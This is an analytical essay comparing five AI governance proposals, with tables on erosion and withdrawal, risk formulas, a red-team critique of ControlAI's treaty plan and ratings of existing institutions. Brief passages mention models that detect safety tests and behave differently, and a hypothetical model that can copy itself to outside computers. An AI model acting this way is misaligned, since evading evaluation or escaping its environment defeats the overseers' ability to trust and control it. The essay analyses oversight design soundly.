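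- Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, also want competing private regulators, but they would require companies to hire one. Governments would set the results that regulators must achieve. The idea dates from 2019, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.
- *A Narrow Path*, a treaty plan from the campaign group ControlAI, begins with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. It would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems or that can escape their environments, and require licences for models above a certain size.
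- Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, adapts the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis to the AI systems that developers use internally. Developers and others would report dangers to a public coordinator, which would pass them to expert groups. Riskier systems would need stronger safeguards.

### Five questions for each proposal

An analyst can ask the same five questions about each proposal. Whose resistance did the author plan for? Whom did the author trust? What evidence would the overseers need? How could gradual pressure weaken the arrangement? What would remain if a key party withdrew?

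| Proposal | Expected resistance | Trusted party | Evidence needed | Route of erosion | After a withdrawal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei | Developers under pressure to move quickly | A government that can block training | Risk assessments, outside tests and reports from embedded evaluators | Officials approve more readily, or read "much stronger" narrowly | Without Congress, only voluntary measures |
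| Ball | Lax private regulators, and interest groups that lobby the state | Private regulators under a narrow government commission | Yearly audits against each regulator's standards | Protection from lawsuits becomes less valuable | A developer that leaves faces ordinary liability |
| Hadfield and Clark | Companies and private regulators that cheat together | Governments that set goals and audit regulators | Measured results, or expert judgement | Governments underfund audits or stop revoking licences | Companies can replace a regulator, but nobody can replace the government |
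| *A Narrow Path* | Developers and states that want superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) | Independent national regulators | Computing power, licences and safety arguments | Officials tolerate small breaches and underreporting | Other states may resume the race |
| Mehta | Companies that game the metrics, and a state that abuses its powers | A public coordinator, and developers that comply | Incident reports and three numerical scores | Lobbying, and scores that lose their meaning | Reports from those who stay, with a gap where the others were |

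The answers about erosion and withdrawal are partly inference, because the proposals usually describe how a system should work in more detail than how it could decay.

### Governments as guardians and as threats

The proposals differ most on the role of the state. Under *A Narrow Path*, national regulators could shut down training, prosecute individuals, and dissolve a company and auction its assets. Those powers, like the blocking power in Amodei's plan, protect the public only if the people who hold them use them for safety.

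Mehta considers how a coordinator could abuse the system. It could use safety reports to spy on companies' capabilities, demand hidden access to their systems or punish companies that had fallen out of political favour. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this threat hard to dismiss. Mehta's remedies include legal limits on how officials use the reports, court review and sunset clauses, which end the system unless the legislature renews it. But a sunset clause also lets opponents abolish the system by doing nothing, which is much easier than passing a repeal.

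Ball worries more about a central regulator's competence. He points to the American agency that enforces export controls on AI chips. The controls often had support from both parties, yet as of 2025 Congress had not given the agency enough money to enforce them properly, and it relied on outdated computer systems. Private regulators could raise money elsewhere, but the commission that supervises them would still need public funds, so Ball's plan reduces this weakness without removing it.

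Hadfield and Clark acknowledge the same problem, conceding that their model "cannot fix a lack of political will". They describe two cases in which governments relied on others to check private companies and then failed to supervise the checking. Credit rating agencies approved bad investments before the 2008 crisis, with legal protection from liability for their errors and no formal government oversight. The aviation regulator's oversight of the Boeing 737 MAX was badly underfunded.

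A lack of political will is also the immediate obstacle for Amodei. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" for Amodei's proposals. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". A constraint map should record that Anthropic might gain from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. However, the plan would also bind Anthropic.

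### What would make developers take part

Hadfield and Clark would compel companies to hire a regulator. Mehta proposes a voluntary pilot that could later become law, assumes that the major developers will comply with whatever rules are adopted, and leaves rogue developers to other measures such as export controls. Ball relies on an incentive, so it is possible to say roughly when a developer would join. Suppose that:

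- q is the chance each year of losing a lawsuit over customers' misuse.
- D is the damages the developer would then pay.
- c is the yearly cost of certification.

A developer that cares only about these costs will join if:

q × D > c

In a hypothetical case, a developer has a 2 percent chance each year of paying $5 billion in damages. Protection from that liability is worth $100 million a year, so the developer has good reason to buy certification at $40 million. If a legislature later caps damages at $1 billion, protection is worth only $20 million and the developer has reason to leave the scheme. Ball also expects a certificate to help developers win corporate customers, so some incentive to stay may remain. But the cap would still remove much of the incentive without changing the scheme's rules, and an analyst who watched only those rules could miss it.

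Ball's main defence against lax private regulators is that if the commission revokes a regulator's licence, every developer that the regulator certified loses its protection, including those that did nothing wrong. This gives developers a reason to avoid regulators known to be lenient. But there are few developers at the frontier, so one regulator might cover half of them, and the commission might hesitate to expose half the industry to lawsuits at once. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and wants the commission to use it only for serious misconduct.

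Hadfield and Clark's proposal is also harder to apply to a small industry. They suggest that a government could supervise five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, which would save a lot of work in a field such as hiring software. But they acknowledge that two or three companies could hardly support a competitive market of regulators. A small group of developers makes the most dangerous models, so the proposal is probably better suited to widespread uses of AI than to frontier models.

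### Evidence that overseers could trust

Hadfield and Clark want governments to judge private regulators by results, such as the accident rate of the self-driving cars they oversee. This works well where accidents are frequent enough to count. Governments can't wait for biological attacks before comparing regulators, so in Hadfield and Clark's example an expert group would decide whether a regulator's testing "warrants high confidence" that a model gives terrorists no significant help. This is a reasonable substitute, but it makes the system depend on a few people's judgement. Hadfield and Clark discuss capture of the private regulators at length but say much less about capture of the expert group.

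Mehta proposes numbers. The first is Effective Compute-at-Risk, or ECAR, an estimate of how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

- C is the effective computing power used to train the model.
- A is its autonomy, from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous system in the industry.
- R is its reach, from 0 to 1, relative to the most widely used model.

A model with C = 10²⁶ operations, A = 0.8 and R = 0.5 scores 4 × 10²⁵. A developer could halve the score by claiming that A is only 0.4. Mehta foresees this and borrows a remedy from banking, where regulators limit how far a bank's own risk model can reduce its requirements. Evaluators would assign the factors from a standard table, and developers would have to publish both their own score and the standard one.

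A relative scale creates a subtler problem. Suppose rivals release agents that are twice as autonomous. The first model's A falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and its score halves, although it is as dangerous as before. If every developer's systems become more autonomous at the same pace, A doesn't change at all. Mehta considers it a virtue that the scale moves with the industry, and adds other signals, such as results on standard tests of autonomous work. Still, a coordinator should also keep a fixed scale, because a relative one could obscure the slow changes it is meant to track.

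The second number counts the hours that experts have spent trying to break a model, with less weight for testers who lack independence or access. Under Mehta's provisional weights, a thousand hours by independent testers with full access count as 1,000, while the same hours through an ordinary public interface count as 200. The number would fall if a company restricted its evaluators' access, which would make this common form of erosion visible. The third number, a robustness score, measures how consistently a model behaves safely under hostile prompts and during long tasks. All three numbers still need a trial with a real developer.

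### Red-teaming *A Narrow Path*

Apart Research, which organises short research competitions on AI safety, ran a policy sprint in which participants looked for weaknesses in ControlAI's plan. One participant examined the plan's opening phase in terms of Chinese political economy, meaning the incentives of the officials, companies and state that would have to carry out the treaty. The participant identified four assumptions, wrote a short scenario in which each one failed, looked for similar behaviour in China's past and suggested fixes.

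| Assumption | Reason for doubt | Suggested repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National regulators can act independently of politicians | Officials struggled to regulate the power industry independently in the early 2000s | Rely on competence and outside verification, as in China's civil nuclear industry |
| Local officials will enforce national rules | Officials in Hebei and Shandong underreported pollution and disabled monitors after 2013 | Use central inspectors, and offer international training that also lets outsiders observe |
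| Companies' internal controls will prevent evasion | The retailer Pinduoduo built apps that exploited flaws in Android phones, and its internal oversight was weak | Record training runs, secure the chips and involve the Communist Party committees inside companies |
| A state that joins will want to stay | China will need foreign chips less as its own industry improves | Offer access to markets, chips and safe models from the start, with sanctions for leaving |

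In the evasion scenario, a laboratory trains several models, partly on grey-market chips, and keeps each below the licensing threshold. Its review board certifies each one. The laboratory then merges them into a much more capable system, and a regulator who sees only the paperwork misses it. The danger comes from reviewing permitted steps separately, as in Sahoo and Shenk's model.

The pollution case is the most persuasive because it includes a remedy that worked. Reporting improved after the central government sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed local officials. The critique also cites the cancelled 2020 share sale of the financial company Ant Group as evidence that Chinese regulators may lack independence. But the cancellation shows that Chinese authorities can restrain a powerful company when the leadership wants them to, since they stopped what would have been the world's largest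 share sale two days before trading was due to begin.

Stronger central control would help against disobedient local officials and companies, but it would also make evasion easier if the central government decided to break the treaty. The participant recognises this risk and isn't sure about recommending central control. Outside inspection is the better safeguard because it doesn't depend on Beijing's intentions, although Beijing would have to admit the inspectors.

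The method can reveal plausible failures but not how likely they are. The participant chose precedents that illustrate each problem, and a set drawn from successful Chinese regulation might look more encouraging. The weaknesses are also not unique to China. American regulators face political pressure too, and according to the critique, the United States and the leading AI companies may currently be the bigger obstacles to progress.

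ControlAI's plan addresses the danger that states will defect, but only in its second phase, after the treaty system is in place. According to the critique, the first offer has to include incentives, because a state decides whether to join partly based on what it would gain from staying. A defender could reasonably reply that governments must agree on what to ban before they negotiate rewards and penalties, but the critique seems right for any treaty that needs both the United States and China.

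### Six dimensions of strain

Rost, whose ratings of American sentencing tools came up in connection with federal preemption, compares arrangements that already exist. He asks one question about each of six dimensions:

- Legitimacy: do those in charge justify their decisions in terms that the people affected could reasonably accept?
- Non-domination: can the people affected challenge decisions effectively?
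- Accountability: can an independent body get information, demand explanations and impose consequences?
- Corrigibility: can outsiders correct or stop the AI system?
- Resilience: does the arrangement have backups, so that one failure doesn't bring it down?
- Subsidiarity: does authority sit at the level where it works best, with room for local choice?

Rost rates each case as strong, adequate, strained or failing by comparing the evidence with a written description of each rating. The cases range from simple statistical tools to the most advanced models, except for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and is included only as an analogy.

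| Case | Legitimacy | Non-domination | Accountability | Corrigibility | Resilience | Subsidiarity | Number strained or failing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentencing tools | Strained | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | 3 |
| US rules for AI medical devices | Adequate | Adequate | Strong | Strong | Strained | Adequate | 1 |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | 3 |
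| IAEA | Adequate | Strained | Strong | Strained | Adequate | Strong | 2 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Failing | Strained | Adequate | 4 |
| AI companies' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Failing | Strained | Failing | Strained | 6 |

Rost, for example, rates accountability in medical devices as strong. The US Food and Drug Administration provides information by publishing summaries of its decisions and keeping a database of harmful incidents. Advisory committees and congressional hearings provide a place for explanations, and the agency can recall a device. Rost adds that another analyst might choose "adequate", because the agency relies heavily on manufacturers' own reports once a device is on sale.

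Rost did all 36 ratings himself, and nobody has tested whether a second assessor would agree with them. He lists three as borderline. Two of these concern the EU AI Act, where he rated subsidiarity and resilience as adequate although many of the bodies involved were not yet working. Lowering both by one step would raise the Act's count of strained or failing ratings from three to five. The Act would then look worse than the UK institute, which has four, and the apparent rise in strain from simple tools to advanced models would be less regular.

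The corrigibility ratings are also open to disagreement. Rost describes "failing" as meaning that no external mechanism can correct or halt the system, and he gives the UK institute this rating because it can't compel a developer to do anything. He rates the companies' voluntary commitments as only strained because developers can correct themselves, even though he finds that no institution can compel them either. Both ratings are defensible, but they treat much the same lack of outside power differently, and a second assessor could easily reverse them.

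Rost also cautions that his ratings can't show whether capability or poor design creates the strain, because the most capable systems in his sample have the weakest institutions. Design seems to matter a great deal, since medical devices involve more sophisticated AI than sentencing tools but have fewer problems.

Rost's most useful point for the five proposals is that disclosure has limits. A law can make a company publish a simple formula that it hides as a trade secret, but disclosure helps much less if an AI model recognises a safety test and behaves differently during it. Rost cites research in which models detected tests with close to 80 percent accuracy. Such behaviour weakens evidence that all five proposals need. It also limits the nuclear comparison in the critique of *A Narrow Path*, because IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges but a test can't prove that an AI model lacks a capability.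 Inspectors could count AI chips, which is one reason to base a treaty on computing power, although developers keep finding ways to get more capability from each chip.

Rost's dimensions also cover whether the public can challenge those who govern AI, which a threat model can miss. For example, a secretive agency with absolute power over AI might be very hard to evade or abolish, and still leave the public with no way to challenge it.

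### Problems with comparing proposals

The five texts differ in how detailed they are, which makes the more detailed ones easier to criticise. Readers can find faults in Mehta's formulas, but they have nothing to check in a plan that only calls for "adequate testing". Applying every proposal to the same case can reduce this unfairness. For example, a developer might discover that a model it uses only internally can copy itself to outside computers, while a rival is a month behind.

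- Under Amodei's plan, embedded evaluators could learn of the problem and the government could block further training.
- Under Ball's, the private regulator could withdraw the developer's certificate, but nobody in the scheme could order it to stop. The developer would remain liable for harm from its own use of the model.
- Under Hadfield and Clark's, the answer depends on whether the government has set a goal for internal use.
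- Under *A Narrow Path*, the system would be illegal and a regulator could shut it down.
- Under Mehta's, a report would go to experts on loss of control who had a prepared response, but in the voluntary pilot the developer could decline to follow it.

*A Narrow Path* is the strictest proposal in this case, but it needs the most political agreement before it can take effect. The order would change in a different case. For example, Ball's proposal has more to offer when customers misuse a released model, since developers want protection for that harm.

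A candid author also risks looking worse than a vague one. Mehta lists seven ways the system could fail, including capture, abuse by the state, rules that only large companies can afford and work moving to countries with weaker rules. An analyst who counted admitted weaknesses would rank Mehta's proposal near the bottom. But as Mehta points out, state abuse threatens any design with a powerful central authority, so it belongs in the assessment of Amodei's blocking power and ControlAI's regulators too. It is fairer to pool every threat that any author names and check each proposal against the whole list. The analyst should also record whether each proposal's author named a threat or left it implicit, because a named threat is more likely to have a planned defence.

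Pooling the threat models reveals several unstated assumptions. Ball openly addresses lax regulators and political interference, but his scheme also relies on lawsuits remaining a serious threat to developers. ControlAI's plan lists defection by states as a threat but, according to the critique, assumes that national regulators can resist their own governments. Mehta, by contrast, explicitly leaves non-compliant developers out of scope, so readers can see the gap, though it is just as large in practice.

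Finally, threats in separate cells of the table may share a cause. If competition between the United States and China intensified, Congress might refuse to slow American companies, Ball's commission might avoid revoking licences, and governments might relax the goals they set for Hadfield and Clark's regulators. The treaty might collapse, and Mehta's coordinator might lose its political support. An analyst who treated these five risks as independent would overestimate the safety of adopting several proposals at once.

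### Combining two proposals

Mehta suggests combining the public coordinator with Hadfield and Clark's private regulators, and the two fit together well. Each private regulator would see mainly its own clients. If the same trick defeated the safeguards of two developers with different regulators, neither regulator might realise that the weakness was common across the industry. A coordinator that received reports from both could notice the shared weakness. The private regulators would also give the coordinator evidence that didn't come from the developers themselves, and the legal duty to hire a regulator would produce some of the compliance that Mehta assumes.

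They would also share a dependence on a government that is willing to act. The effect of this can be calculated with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the government loses interest, in which case both systems fail. Otherwise, each has a 25 percent chance of failing for its own reasons. Either system alone then fails with a probability of:

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 40 percent

If the failures were independent, the chance that both failed would be 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent. The true figure is higher:

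0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 25 percent

Adding the second system is still worthwhile, since it cuts the risk from 40 to 25 percent. But improving either system further can't bring the risk below 20 percent. That requires a defence against the shared cause, such as a court that can order officials to act or funding that doesn't depend on the current government.

The calculation assumes that either system could catch a danger alone. The two would not be fully independent, however, because the coordinator would rely on the private regulators' reports. A regulator could attract clients by reporting less, and the industry would then look safer to the coordinator than it was. Mehta's channel for reports from independent researchers and government testers would help if they had enough access to find problems themselves. A government could also assign regulators to companies instead of letting companies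 choose, but this would give up much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark want.
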